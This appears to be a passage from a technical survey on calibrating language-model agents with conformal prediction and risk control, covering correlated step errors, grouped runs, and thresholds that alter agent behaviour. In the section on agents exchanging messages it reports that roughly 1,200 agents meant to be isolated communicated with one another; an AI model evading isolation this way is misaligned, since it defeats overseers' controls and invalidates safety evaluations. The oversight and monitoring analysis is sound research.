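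One failure of pooling clearly happens because the threshold falls to zero. Under one of the scores tested, the agent's favourite action always scores zero. If the favourite is correct at a little over 70% of the calibration steps, the threshold for 70% coverage is zero, and the set contains only the favourite. Coverage then equals the agent's accuracy, which was 62% for DUET in the new buildings. Allowing more errors doesn't change coverage, because the set can't shrink further. The worst-step score is much less likely to produce a zero threshold, since a run scores zero only if the favourite is correct at every step.

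To test the theorem by itself, the experiment also included 300 random splits of runs from the same pool into calibration and test sets. Average whole-run coverage was within 0.0017 of the target in all six combinations and at all three error levels. This mostly confirms the arithmetic, since a random split makes the runs exchangeable by construction. But the guarantee held even though the steps within those runs depended on one another as strongly as steps usually do on a route through a building.

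When the thresholds were applied to new buildings, whole-run coverage stayed above the target in only one of the six combinations, HAMT on REVERIE. The paper's headline result, that the method met every target in new buildings, is about the average share of steps covered, an easier standard. A route with nine of its ten steps covered counts as 90% under that standard but as a miss for whole-run coverage. Dependence between steps can't explain the drop, because steps were also dependent in the random splits.

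### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated run

A different approach is to have the agent report a probability of being right at each step, then multiply the probabilities to get a success rate for the run. Lin and colleagues show that this can fail even if every reported probability is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the search and the refund call are each right in 90% of runs. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two being right, then

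$$P(\text{both right}) = 0.9 \times 0.9 + \rho \sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1}\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.81 + 0.09\rho.$$

Suppose a run has two steps, and each is right 90% of the time. Both are right 90% of the time if they fail in the same runs, 80% if they never fail in the same run, and 81% only if their failures are independent. An agent that reports 90% at both steps is perfectly calibrated step by step in all three cases, so you can't tell from its reports which case applies. For ten such steps, the success rate could be anything from 0 to 90%, while multiplying the ten reported probabilities gives 35%.

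This calculation assumes that a run succeeds only if every step does. The assumption fails when an agent notices a failed tool call and tries again, and the developer can then infer even less about the run from the step probabilities.

How strongly errors are correlated depends on the task. Lin and colleagues first gave models chains of four unrelated questions, either in one shared context or in separate contexts. The correlation between errors was 0.089 for grade-school maths questions in a shared context and close to zero in the other three conditions. These low correlations are unsurprising because the answer to one question had no bearing on the next.

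They then ran two small open-weight models on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent does chores and each action changes what it can do next. They measured the correlation between whether a step was right and whether all earlier steps were right. To keep differences in difficulty between games from inflating this correlation, they compared repeated attempts at the same game.

| A step counts as right if the action | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
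|---|---|---|
| takes the agent no further from the goal | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| is one the simulation allows | 0.178 | 0.267 |
| brings the agent closer to the goal | 0.395 | 0.265 |

All the correlations are positive, though the 0.021 is compatible with zero. They vary by a factor of ten depending on how a right step is defined, so a single figure for the correlation between steps would mean little. Even under the weakest definition, multiplying the Qwen model's success rates for the first 20 steps gave 49%, but the model completed all 20 without an error in 62% of episodes. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%.

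Positive correlation therefore makes multiplication too pessimistic, but in the question chains the multiplied confidences were far too optimistic. The models were overconfident at each step, and multiplication turned step calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 into errors of 0.36 to 0.53 for the whole chain. In the one condition with a measurable correlation, overconfidence had about ten times the effect of dependence. A developer who wants calibrated probabilities for runs should probably address the agent's overconfidence before dependence between steps.

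Dependence between steps doesn't invalidate a conformal threshold, because the threshold uses only the order of the run scores. The product formula $1 - \prod_j(1 - S_j)$ assumes that steps fail independently, but it is still a valid run score when they don't.

### A limit on accepted failures

Covering the correct action at every step suits a navigation agent with a short list of moves. For the refund agent, the developer cares more about how often a bad run gets through. Conformal risk control addresses this by putting a limit on the average of a loss. Opoku and Banahene use the accepted-run loss, $L_i(\lambda)$, which is 1 if run $i$ scores at or below the threshold $\lambda$ and failed, and 0 otherwise. The developer picks the loosest threshold that satisfies

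$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda)\right) \le \alpha.$$

With 199 calibration runs and a target of 8%, the developer can accept at most 15 failed runs without review, because $(1+15)/200 = 0.08$. If 40 of the runs failed, she can sort those 40 by score and raise the threshold until just before it reaches the 16th. If only 12 failed, she can accept every run without review, since the agent already meets the target.

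By their Theorem 1, the next run's expected loss is then at most 8% if complete runs are exchangeable. To see why, suppose the developer already knew how the next run would turn out. She could choose the loosest threshold, $\lambda^*$, at which the average loss over all 200 runs is at most 8%. Reordering the 200 runs doesn't change $\lambda^*$, so the next run is equally likely to be any of them, and its expected loss at $\lambda^*$ is at most 8%. In reality she doesn't know the next run's loss, so she assumes the largest possible loss, which is the extra 1 in the formula. Her threshold is therefore never looser than $\lambda^*$. Tightening a threshold can't turn a rejected failure into an accepted one, so the next run's loss is no higher at her threshold than at $\lambda^*$.

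Opoku and Banahene search a finite grid of thresholds and allow for a small error from using a grid. That allowance seems unnecessary if the developer fixes the grid beforehand and includes a threshold that rejects everything, because the argument then holds exactly.

The last step of the proof requires that the loss never fall as the threshold loosens. If the loss could rise and fall freely, each threshold would in effect be a separate version of the agent. Suppose there were thirty such versions, each failing 10% of the time independently of the others. Each would have about a 15% chance of passing with at most 15 failures in 199 runs, so the chance that at least one passed would be over 99%. The developer would choose a version that had passed by luck, and its next run would still fail with probability 10%. Accept-or-reject thresholds don't offer thirty separate chances to pass, because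 a looser threshold accepts every failure that a stricter one accepts.

Opoku and Banahene call the condition natural for agents that respond to a high score by giving up, asking a person or searching again. It clearly holds for giving up and asking a person, but it is less clear for searching again, because the second search may find a worse page than the first. In that case, a looser threshold that left the original run alone could produce the lower loss.

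If the condition fails, the developer can test each setting separately. Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, do this for robots that work with people. For every combination of settings, they test the hypothesis that the risk over whole sequences is above the limit, and they keep only the combinations for which they can reject it after correcting for the number of tests. This also lets them limit several risks at once, such as the chance of failure and the chance of asking for help. The result holds with high probability over calibration sets, assuming the runs in them are i.i.d.

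The order of the refund agent's steps is useful in practice because neither the worst-step score nor the product score can go down as a run continues. Once the score passes the threshold, the developer knows she will reject the run, so she can stop the agent before it pays anyone. Stopping early doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a stopped run has an accepted-run loss of zero, the same as a run that finishes and is rejected. A score based on the average risk per step doesn't allow early stopping, since a few safe steps at the end could bring it back below the threshold.

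### Failures that the final answer hides

All of this depends on what counts as a failure. The split between visible and hidden failures that Opoku and Banahene describe is their Proposition 1, and its proof is short. Let $A$ be 1 if the developer accepts a run, $V$ be 1 if the final answer is visibly wrong, and $U$ be 1 if an earlier step failed. A run fails if either $U$ or $V$ is 1, which makes the failure label $V + (1-V)U$. Multiplying by $A$ and taking averages gives

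$$\mathbb{E}[A \cdot \text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}[AV] + \mathbb{E}[A(1-V)U].$$

Checking only final answers controls the first term on the right but not the second.

Opoku and Banahene present this as a weakness of scores based on the final answer, but the labels matter at least as much. Suppose 10% of runs contain a hidden failure, no run contains a visible one, and the final-answer score is unrelated to the hidden failures. If the labels record only visible failures, the calibration data show no failures, the developer accepts every run, and 10% of all runs are accepted failures despite a target of 8%. If reviewers also check the earlier steps, the guarantee holds even with the same poor score, because the threshold tightens until about 80% of runs pass, and 10% of 80% is 8%.

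However, the 20% of runs that go to a person are then just as likely as the rest to contain a hidden failure. A score that included the retriever's confidence in the policy page could send the person the runs that need checking.

### The failure rate among accepted runs

In the example just given, the developer meets her 8% target, yet 10% of the runs she accepts are failures. The target limits accepted failures as a share of all runs, and a customer whose refund went through unreviewed is likely to care about a different quantity:

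$$P(\text{failed} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{P(\text{accepted and failed})}{P(\text{accepted})}.$$

If the developer accepts only 20% of runs, an 8% target allows up to 40% of the accepted runs to be failures. Cautious settings can accept very few runs in practice. In one of Opoku and Banahene's stress tests, the full method accepted only about one run in ten, although the measured loss there was far below the target.

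Conformal risk control can't use this ratio directly as its loss, because the ratio can fall as the threshold loosens. If the lowest-scoring run failed and the next nine succeeded, accepting only the first run gives a failure rate of 100%, while accepting all ten gives 10%.

### What the history so far reveals

The guarantee also averages over everything that might happen during a run. Suppose 90% of a navigation agent's routes are easy and always covered, while the other 10% are hard and never covered. Whole-run coverage is 90%, as promised, but anyone who sees the agent start a hard route knows that its prediction sets will miss a correct action somewhere. Ren and colleagues adjust their threshold so that coverage holds for 99% of calibration sets. This accounts for unlucky calibration data, but the coverage is still an average over new tasks.

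Earlier steps can be very informative about whether a run will succeed. In the household simulation, the Qwen model succeeded in 51% of episodes overall but in only 10% of those in which it made an error. The first error typically came about a third of the way through, and the model's stated confidence in its action at that step averaged 86%. In about 60% of these episodes, the agent made up the lost progress, measured by the number of steps still needed, but it usually ran out of steps before finishing.

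A person deciding whether to interrupt a run would want the probability of failure given everything that has happened so far. Lin and colleagues recommend estimating the chance of a first error at each step, given that all the earlier steps were right. But long runs without an error are scarce. If the chance of a first error is 5% at every step, about 180 of 500 labelled runs are still free of errors after 20 steps, and only about 38 after 50. Conditioning on details of the history as well, such as which page the search returned, splits those runs into even smaller groups.

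## When runs depend on one another

Dependence between steps within a run is harmless because the proof treats the whole run as one item. If runs depend on one another, the average guarantee still holds as long as the next run is related to the calibration runs in the same way that they are related to one another. It can fail if the calibration runs have something in common that the next run lacks.

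### Where the dependence comes from

A developer who is short of tasks may run the agent ten times on each one. The ten attempts share a request, so an ambiguous request will cause most of them to fail. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a language model, in which four of 328 test prompts produced a response rated more harmful than a fixed refusal. One of the four disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, warns against counting repeated answers to one question as independent data, an error that Hurlbert named pseudoreplication.

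Different tasks can also share a setting. Coding tasks from one repository share its layout and conventions, and requests from one user reflect that user's habits. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same pattern in reading tests with several questions about one passage.

Timing can also link runs. An agent with a memory may write a note at the end of one run and read it at the start of the next. An outage of the refund tool affects every run that afternoon, whoever the customer is. Agents that work at the same time may send each other results, so one wrong result can cause errors in many runs.

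### When the next run shares the cause

Runs that all read the same outdated policy page, before and after release, are dependent but still exchangeable, so the guarantee holds. It can fail when a shared cause is temporary.

Suppose the refund tool is down on one day in twenty, and runs on those days score higher than any ordinary run. The developer takes one run from each of 99 randomly chosen days and sets a threshold for 90% coverage. A run from another randomly chosen day is exchangeable with these, so the guarantee holds on average. But a typical threshold will cover about 95% of runs on an ordinary day and none on an outage day.

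Suppose she collects all 99 runs in one afternoon and applies the threshold to a run later that afternoon. The guarantee holds again, whether or not the tool is working, because all 100 runs meet the same conditions. If she keeps the threshold for the following month, it may be far off, because each new day is a new group whose conditions may differ. A threshold set during an outage will let through practically every ordinary run, including those with bad refunds. A threshold set on an ordinary afternoon will cover about 90% of ordinary runs but none during outages.

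The same data can therefore need different treatment depending on where the next run comes from. *GYROval* cites a similar result by Abadie and colleagues, that the decision to correct standard errors for groups should depend on how the sampling worked, and not on correlation within groups alone.

### Ten repositories with fifty runs each

Suppose a developer has 500 calibration runs of a coding agent, 50 from each of ten repositories. She wants to know how much information they carry about the agent's failure rate across repositories in general. Let each outcome have variance $\sigma^2$, let any two outcomes from the same repository have correlation $\rho$, and let outcomes from different repositories be uncorrelated. With $n$ runs in groups of $m$, the variance of their sum has $n$ variance terms and $n(m-1)$ covariance terms of size $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives

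$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The survey statistician Leslie Kish called the factor in brackets the design effect. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would estimate the mean equally well. (Reweighting runs also reduces the effective sample size, by a different formula.) With a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is $1 + 49 \times 0.2 = 10.8$, so the 500 runs estimate the mean about as well as 46 independent runs would.

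If 10% of the runs failed, treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 13% for the failure rate. Correcting for dependence within repositories widens it to about 1% to 19%. Even this is probably too narrow, because ten repositories are too few to estimate the variation between repositories well. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for such corrections and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests with a nominal 5% error rate have an actual error rate of 8% to 12%. In simulations with grouped questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that only a Bayesian model of the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

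Collecting more runs from the same ten repositories hardly helps, since the effective sample size can never exceed $10/0.2 = 50$. With 500 runs from each repository, it is still just under 50. Spreading the original 500 runs over 50 repositories would raise the effective sample size to about 179.

An effective sample size describes the precision of an average. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls its use in a binomial formula a first-order heuristic. It also can't replace the number of runs in the conformal recipe. The recipe gives a finite threshold at a 5% error level with 46 independent runs, but no method can guarantee that level for a new repository from these 500 runs without further assumptions, because the scores might differ only between repositories, and there are only ten.

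### One score from each repository

*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) treats prediction for a known group and prediction for a new one as separate problems. If the next run comes from one of the ten repositories, the developer can calibrate on that repository's 50 runs. At a 5% error level, the threshold is the 49th smallest of the 50 scores.

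The simplest valid method for an eleventh repository is to draw one run at random from each of the first ten. If the repositories are exchangeable, these ten scores are exchangeable with the score of a random run from the new one. At a 10% error level, the threshold is the score in position $\lceil 11 \times 0.9 \rceil = 10$, the largest, which gives coverage of 10/11, or about 91%. At 5%, the threshold would be the 11th smallest of ten scores, so it is not finite, and at least 19 repositories are needed to make it finite. At the 5% level, 500 runs are therefore too few for a new repository, even though 50 are enough for a known one.

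Pooling all 500 scores hides this limit because the ordinary recipe then gives a finite threshold at 5%, the 476th smallest score. But pooled runs can mislead in the same way as pooled steps. If scores differed only between repositories, coverage in an eleventh repository would be about 91% instead of 95%.

Drawing one run from each repository discards 490 of the 500 runs, and a second draw may give a quite different threshold. Dunn and colleagues also repeat the draw many times and average the resulting p-values. They prove a weaker guarantee for this method, coverage of at least $1-2\alpha$, but found coverage close to $1-\alpha$ in practice.

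### Hierarchical exchangeability

In *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) show how to use every run without weakening the guarantee. They write each group as a sequence $\tilde Z_k = (Z_{k,1}, \dots, Z_{k,N_k})$, where $N_k$ is the number of items in group $k$. With $K$ calibration groups and one new group, the data are hierarchically exchangeable if they meet two conditions.

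- **Across groups:** for every permutation $\sigma$ of the $K+1$ groups, $(\tilde Z_1, \dots, \tilde Z_{K+1}) \stackrel{d}{=} (\tilde Z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, \tilde Z_{\sigma(K+1)})$.
- **Within each group:** given the group's size, reordering its items leaves the joint distribution of all the data unchanged.

The developer may swap two repositories along with all their runs, and she may shuffle the runs within either one, but she may not swap individual runs between repositories. De Finetti's partial exchangeability also allows shuffling within types, but the symmetry between repositories is what lets her infer something about one she has never seen.

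Their method, hierarchical conformal prediction, changes the weights in the ordinary recipe:

1. Build the scoring rule on separate groups.
2. Give each of the $K$ calibration groups a weight of $1/(K+1)$ and divide it equally among the group's scores.
3. Put the remaining $1/(K+1)$ on an infinite score, which stands in for the new group.
4. Go through the scores from smallest to largest, adding up their weights, and stop when the total reaches $1-\alpha$. That score is the threshold.

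In the example, each of the 500 scores has a weight of 1/550, and the infinite score has a weight of 50/550. At a 10% error level, the weights, added from the smallest score up, must reach 495/550, so the threshold is the 495th smallest score, whereas the pooled recipe would take the 451st. At 5%, the 500 finite scores together have too little weight, so the threshold is infinite.

To see why this works, suppose the developer had a full set of runs from the new repository. She could give all eleven repositories equal weight and find the lowest score such that runs at or below it carry at least 90% of the total weight. Reordering the repositories, or the runs inside them, wouldn't change this score. By symmetry, the next run is equally likely to come from any of the eleven repositories and to be any run within it, so it has at least a 90% chance of scoring at or below that value. She doesn't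 have the new repository's scores, so the method treats them all as infinite, which can only raise the threshold.

Coverage can be much higher than necessary when there are few groups. Lee and colleagues show that, if scores have no ties, coverage with $K$ groups is at most $1-\alpha+2/(K+1)$. At a 10% error level, this bound is about 92% with 100 groups, but with ten groups it is above 100% and therefore doesn't limit coverage.

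The guarantee also averages over easy and hard repositories, just as whole-run coverage averages over easy and hard routes. For independent repeated attempts at each task, Lee and colleagues offer a stricter version that controls the average squared miss rate, which gives more weight to tasks where nearly every attempt scores above the threshold. The stricter version raises the threshold only slightly when the underlying model is accurate and more when it isn't.

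### Using a few runs from the new group

A developer who starts work on a new repository soon has some runs from it. Hierarchical conformal prediction can't use them, because a repository with 13 runs so far isn't exchangeable with others that have 50 each. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) solves this by giving the new group a borrowed size.

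Suppose the new group has $o$ runs so far. The method selects earlier groups with more than $o$ runs, picks one at random as a "donor", and removes it from the calibration data. It then treats the new group as if it will eventually have as many runs as the donor. Groups outside the selection can train a general scoring rule. The method can also adapt the rule to the new group using the first half of its $o$ runs, provided it uses the same number of runs to adapt the rule to each other group. It again gives each group equal weight when setting the threshold. The new group's remaining scores receive their usual shares of its weight, and only the share for the runs still to come is assigned to the infinite score.

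In a simulation with 20 groups of 21 observations, half of them for calibration, the older method gave infinite intervals at a 5% error level. The new method gave finite intervals once it had 14 observations from the new group. At a 10% error level, its intervals were 60% narrower with 20 observations from the new group than with none. Coverage was 89%, about one standard error below the 90% target. On survey data about incomes in different parts of California, 20 answers from a new area narrowed the intervals by 67%, and coverage was 94%.

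Whether this helps the coding agent depends on the number of repositories. If there are ten repositories of 50 runs each, the scoring rule is fixed in advance and there is no adaptation to the new group, the weight on the infinite score is $(50-o)/500$, where $o$ is the number of runs observed from the new repository. A finite threshold at 5% then requires 25 runs from the new repository, whereas ordinary conformal prediction would require only 19. With 15 earlier repositories, the method requires only 13.

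The guarantee from Mallick and colleagues also assumes that a group's size is unrelated to how its items behave. A popular software project may supply more runs and also be easier for the agent, because its code is better documented or appeared more often in training. Their experiments suggest that a moderate link between size and behavior does little damage, but the guarantee no longer applies.

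### When runs share a memory

Both methods assume symmetry within a group. Mallick and colleagues make the stronger assumption that items are i.i.d. given the group's distribution. An agent that keeps notes on each user can violate either assumption.

Runs can influence later runs and still be exchangeable. Suppose that after $f$ failures in $r$ runs, the next run fails with probability $(f+1)/(r+2)$. Each failure makes another more likely, but a failure followed by two successes has the same probability, 1/12, as two successes followed by a failure. The runs are exchangeable because the rule weights all past runs equally and keeps the overall chance of failure the same at every position.

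Real memories are unlikely to affect all runs equally. The first run for a user starts with no notes and the fiftieth with many. If notes help, later runs tend to score lower. If the agent writes down a wrong refund limit in run 20, the mistake can affect run 21 but not run 19. Assigning tasks in random order doesn't make the runs exchangeable, because the memory still grows with each run. A threshold based on all 50 runs of existing users could then be too strict for a new user's first few runs and send too many of them to a person. If notes accumulate errors instead, the threshold could be too strict for long-standing users.

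One remedy is to start every run from the same saved copy of the memory and discard whatever the run adds. That makes symmetry within a group plausible, but the agent must work the same way after release. A developer who wants the memory to keep growing can compare runs at the same position in each user's history. If users' complete histories are exchangeable, their tenth runs are too, for the same reason that exchangeable runs have exchangeable scores. This comparison gives only one score per user, so a finite threshold at 5% for tenth runs requires at least 19 users.

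Grouping runs by user doesn't account for a tool outage that affects many users at once. If the outage falls entirely within the calibration period, even whole user histories may not be exchangeable with later ones. Spreading each user's calibration runs over many days makes it less likely that a short outage will affect the whole sample.

### Calibrating by repository

*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, August 2026) studies an agent that reads a bug report and finds the files that need changing. The paper uses 499 tasks from 12 repositories, and 230 of the tasks (46%) come from Django, a web framework. The next largest repository supplies 75 tasks, and the smallest supplies only one.

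Pooled calibration on such a sample can look fine overall but fail outside Django. If a threshold covered 99% of Django runs and 82% of the rest, overall coverage would be about 90%. For this reason, He and colleagues calibrate separately for each repository and favour reporting coverage gaps by repository, but they give no coverage figures to show how much this helped.

Calibrating each project separately suits a developer who will keep working on the same projects, but some projects have too few tasks. A finite threshold needs at least nine tasks at a 10% error level and 19 at 5%. Of the 12 repositories, three have fewer than nine tasks and four have fewer than 19. The developer also can't infer anything about a thirteenth project from a threshold calibrated only on Django.

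Hierarchical conformal prediction could give a threshold for that project at 10%, but it would give each repository a weight of 1/13, so the single run from the smallest would count as much as all 230 Django runs together. If that run had the highest score, its score would become the threshold. Ten tasks from each of 50 projects would work much better for this purpose than 499 tasks from 12.

### Agents that exchange messages

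All these methods require the developer to know which runs belong together. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated. A developer who counts runs as separate because she set them up to be isolated could be badly wrong about her sample size.

Suppose 1,200 calibration runs had all exchanged messages. If the correlation between any two runs were only 0.01, the design effect would be about 13 and the effective sample size about 92. If the correlation were 0.2, the effective sample size would be about five. If the next run came from a new population of agents, hierarchical conformal prediction would treat the 1,200 runs as one group and give half the weight to the infinite score. The threshold would then be infinite for any error level below 50%.

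If calibration runs were isolated but the agents communicate after release, each deployed agent observes messages from other agents, which no calibration run contains. The deployed runs are then not exchangeable with the isolated ones, even if the model and its instructions are the same, and collecting more isolated runs won't fix that. The developer could instead run whole populations of communicating agents and treat each population as one group. At a 5% error level, she would need at least 19 populations.

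## When the agent or its safeguards change the runs

If a developer changes the agent's model, instructions or safeguards after calibration, they are applying a threshold calibrated on one system to a different one. How much this matters depends on which part of a run's probability the change alters.

### The parts of a run's probability

Let $h_j$ be the history before step $j$, meaning the request and every action and observation so far. If $p$ is the distribution of requests, $\pi$ the agent's policy and $q$ the rule by which the environment responds, then a run has probability

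$$P(\tau) = p(X)\,\left[\prod_{j=1}^{T} \pi(A_j \mid h_j)\, q(O_j \mid h_j, A_j)\right] \pi(Y \mid h_{T+1}).$$

For the kettle refund, $p$ gives the chance that a customer sends this complaint, $\pi$ the chance that the agent searches for the refund policy, and $q$ the chance that the search returns the current page. The agent also chooses its final message according to $\pi$.

| Change | Part it alters |
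|---|---|
| More disputes after Christmas | $p$ |
| New model, new instructions or more random sampling | $\pi$ |
| New help pages or a tool outage | $q$ |
| A safeguard that makes the agent search again | $\pi$ |
| Fraudsters learning which requests get through | $p$ |

A change to one part can show up elsewhere in the record. If new instructions make the agent search for "broken kettle" instead of "refund policy", the search tool will return different pages even though $q$ has not changed. An engineer who reads only the tool logs could wrongly blame the tool.

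### A threshold that changes the agent

A threshold that only accepts or rejects finished runs appears nowhere in this formula. The agent does the same things whether the threshold is 0.3 or 0.6, so the developer can try out any number of thresholds on one set of recorded runs. (This assumes that rejections don't affect later runs, for instance because customers rephrase a rejected request and send it again.)

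But if the agent searches again whenever a search looks too risky, the threshold becomes part of $\pi$. The developer needs runs to choose the threshold, but the runs she will get depend on that choice.

Suppose 80% of requests are clear. Searches for these always get a low risk score, and the page is wrong 5% of the time. The other 20% are obscure. For these, each search independently has a 10% chance of a low risk score, and the page is wrong half the time whatever the score. If the developer rejects every run with a risky search, accepted failures make up 5% of all runs, with 4% from clear requests and 1% from obscure ones. If the agent instead searches until the score is low, every run is eventually accepted and accepted failures rise to 14%. If it is allowed only one extra search, they rise to 5.9%. The recorded runs contain no second searches, so the developer can't see either increase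 in them.

The same circularity occurs in robotics. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that keep a machine inside a safe region. Such a controller relies on an imperfect model of the machine, so it adds a safety margin based on the model's errors in past runs. But the margin changes how the machine moves, which in turn changes the model's errors.

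In their example, the model predicts that an object will move in the direction it is pushed, but the object actually moves the opposite way. The safe region is everything to the right of a line. During calibration, the controller always pushes left, so the object moves right and every run is safe. With the calibrated margin added, the new controller responds to the nearby line by pushing right, which moves the object left across the line. A larger margin makes the controller push harder.

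### Two uses of the threshold in ToolChain-CRC

Opoku and Banahene's main theorem concerns using their threshold to accept finished runs. Their deployment procedure also applies the threshold while the agent is working. If the score crosses it, the agent may give up, retrieve again, call a safer tool or send the case to a person.

The theorem covers the first use but not all of the second. The loss is zero whenever the system intervenes, which is right if the agent gives up or a person takes over, because no unreviewed refund goes out. But if the intervention is a second search, the run continues and can still end in a wrong refund. In the example above, unlimited searching adds nine percentage points of accepted failures, all from runs to which the calibration formula assigns zero loss.

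Their assumption that a looser threshold never lowers the loss also refers to "the same underlying run". But when the threshold determines whether the agent searches again, different thresholds produce different runs.

The product score never falls, so a run that crossed the threshold because of a bad search stays above it no matter how good the second search is. The developer could leave the first search out of the score, but then she would no longer be using the scoring rule she calibrated.

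In the paper's live benchmark, an agent fetches a passage from a public question-answering dataset, sometimes uses a counting tool, checks whether the passage supports its answer, and then either answers or intervenes. After the tasks were made harder, accepted failures were 5.5% of runs, against a target of 8%, and the system intervened on 86% of tasks. The decision comes at the end of the agent's loop, so these results are evidence about accepting and stopping, and don't measure how often runs fail when they continue after an intervention. The guarantee for the paper's separate alarm limits false alarms while the agent is performing acceptably, but doesn't limit failures after an alarm has changed what the agent does next.

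A developer can avoid the circularity by using two thresholds. She first fixes the rule for searching again, for example one extra search if the risk is above 0.3, and builds it into the agent. She then collects calibration runs with the rule switched on and uses them to set a second threshold, which is used only to accept or reject the agent's output. These runs include second searches, and the second threshold doesn't change the runs.

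Choosing the search rule itself from calibration data takes more runs. With 200 tasks and 20 candidate rules, she would need 4,000, because each rule can send the agent down a different path. The loss may also rise and fall as the rule changes. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) extends conformal risk control to such losses, but its theorem requires each run's loss to change gradually with the setting. A pass-or-fail label jumps from 0 to 1, so testing each rule separately, as Lidard and colleagues do, seems more suitable here.

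### Calibrating on corrected paths

Asking a person for help can also change the rest of a run. KnowNo, the robot planner built by Ren and colleagues, calibrates on sequences in which every earlier action was right, so the score for each step describes how the planner does when it has made no mistakes so far. The refund agent's equivalent would be to score the refund call only in runs where the search had found the current policy, although in use the agent sometimes works from the wrong page.

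The guarantee can still hold if the agent stays on the correct path. KnowNo's robot acts alone only when its set of plausible actions contains one action, and otherwise asks a person. Suppose the person always picks the right action when it is in the set. At the first step, if the set contains the right action, the robot takes it, either because it's the only one or because the person chose it. The second step then starts from a correct history, as in calibration, and the same reasoning applies. The robot can leave the path only at a step where its set misses the right action, and the calibrated threshold limits the probability that this happens at any step of a run.

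The argument assumes that the person answers reliably. If the robot asks five questions per run on average and the person answers each one wrongly 2% of the time, human error causes at most another 10% of runs to leave the path, which lowers a 90% guarantee to 80%.

*ENCP* has a looser rule for its navigation agents, which ask for help only when the set exceeds a fixed size. If the limit is three and the set contains two actions, the agent chooses by itself and may choose the wrong one even when the set contains the right one. That step still counts as a success under the theorem, which covers whether the sets contain the correct actions, not whether the agent takes them.

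The guarantee for steps after a wrong turn depends on how the calibration runs were produced. If they followed an expert's route, they don't show what the agent's scores look like after a mistake. If the agent made its own choices without help, the runs include mistakes but not routes that a person corrected halfway. In either case, the developer can make the calibration runs match deployment by collecting them with the same rule for when the agent asks for help, and the same kind of people answering, as after release. This takes more work than replaying expert routes, since someone has to answer the agent's questions during calibration.

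The difference could be large, because the agent in Lin and colleagues' household simulation rarely succeeded after an error, and runs along corrected paths contain no such errors.

### Recalibrating after each change

Work on robots and vehicles offers two direct ways to deal with the circularity. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, consider a car driving near a pedestrian. The car predicts the pedestrian's path and keeps clear of a zone around it. The run score is the pedestrian's largest distance from the predicted path, and the zone's radius is calibrated with the aim of covering 90% of such scores, but the pedestrian reacts to the car.

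Simply recalibrating after each change can fail badly. In their simulation, the car starts with a very large radius and stays far away, so the pedestrian hardly deviates from the prediction. Recalibration then gives a small radius, the car drives closer, and the pedestrian moves aside and out of the zone. Coverage falls to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovers only once the radius has settled.

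Their remedy adds an allowance for the next change. If $q$ is the radius calibrated on the latest runs, $r$ the radius used to collect them, and $r'$ the next radius, they require

$$r' \ge q + \kappa\,|r' - r|.$$

The constant $\kappa$ limits how much a run's score can rise for each metre of change in the radius. With $r = 2$ metres, $q = 1$ metre and $\kappa = 0.5$, the smallest radius allowed is 1.33 metres. The next round starts from that radius, so the radius shrinks gradually.

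Each new radius has the promised coverage with high probability over the calibration data, provided that the car starts with a safe radius and that small changes in its plan cause only small changes in the pedestrian's path. With 1,000 runs per round, the method kept coverage at the 90% target while the radius settled at about 0.78 metres. In a second test, with a drone flying among five others, the radius fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre. The proof that the radius converges requires $\kappa$ below 1/3, but $\kappa$ was 0.6 in this test, so the convergence seen in this one simulation doesn't follow from the theorem. Plain recalibration also kept its coverage in the drone test. The paper attributes this to the other drones having learned to avoid collisions and therefore reacting little to the changes.

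Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, look instead for a threshold that is right for the runs it produces. They alternate between calibrating on recent runs and collecting new runs under the resulting threshold. If each round shrinks the difference between any two starting distributions by at least a fixed proportion, a standard theorem ensures that the process converges to a single distribution with such a threshold. In simulations with two and three vehicles, success rates improved by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that this result establishes convergence but not coverage after each update, so a developer has no guarantee for refunds paid before the process converges.

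The shrinking condition can easily fail for a language-model agent. Suppose the refund agent searches again when its running score passes the threshold, and every month the developer resets the threshold to the 90th percentile of last month's run scores. When the threshold is 0.3, the agent often searches again, each extra step raises the product score, and the 90th percentile is 0.6. When the threshold is 0.6, the agent seldom searches again, and the percentile is 0.3. The threshold then alternates between the two values and is wrong every month. Moving it only halfway to the new value would help here, and Binny and Dixit's procedure includes smoothing of this kind.

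The condition on small changes is also hard to defend for individual runs. Changing one word in a search can bring up a different page, which can determine whether the agent pays. Even when responses are smooth, the limit can grow quickly with the length of the run. If each step can enlarge a difference by 10%, the difference can be 117 times as large after 50 steps, and a limit that loose is useless for a score between 0 and 1.

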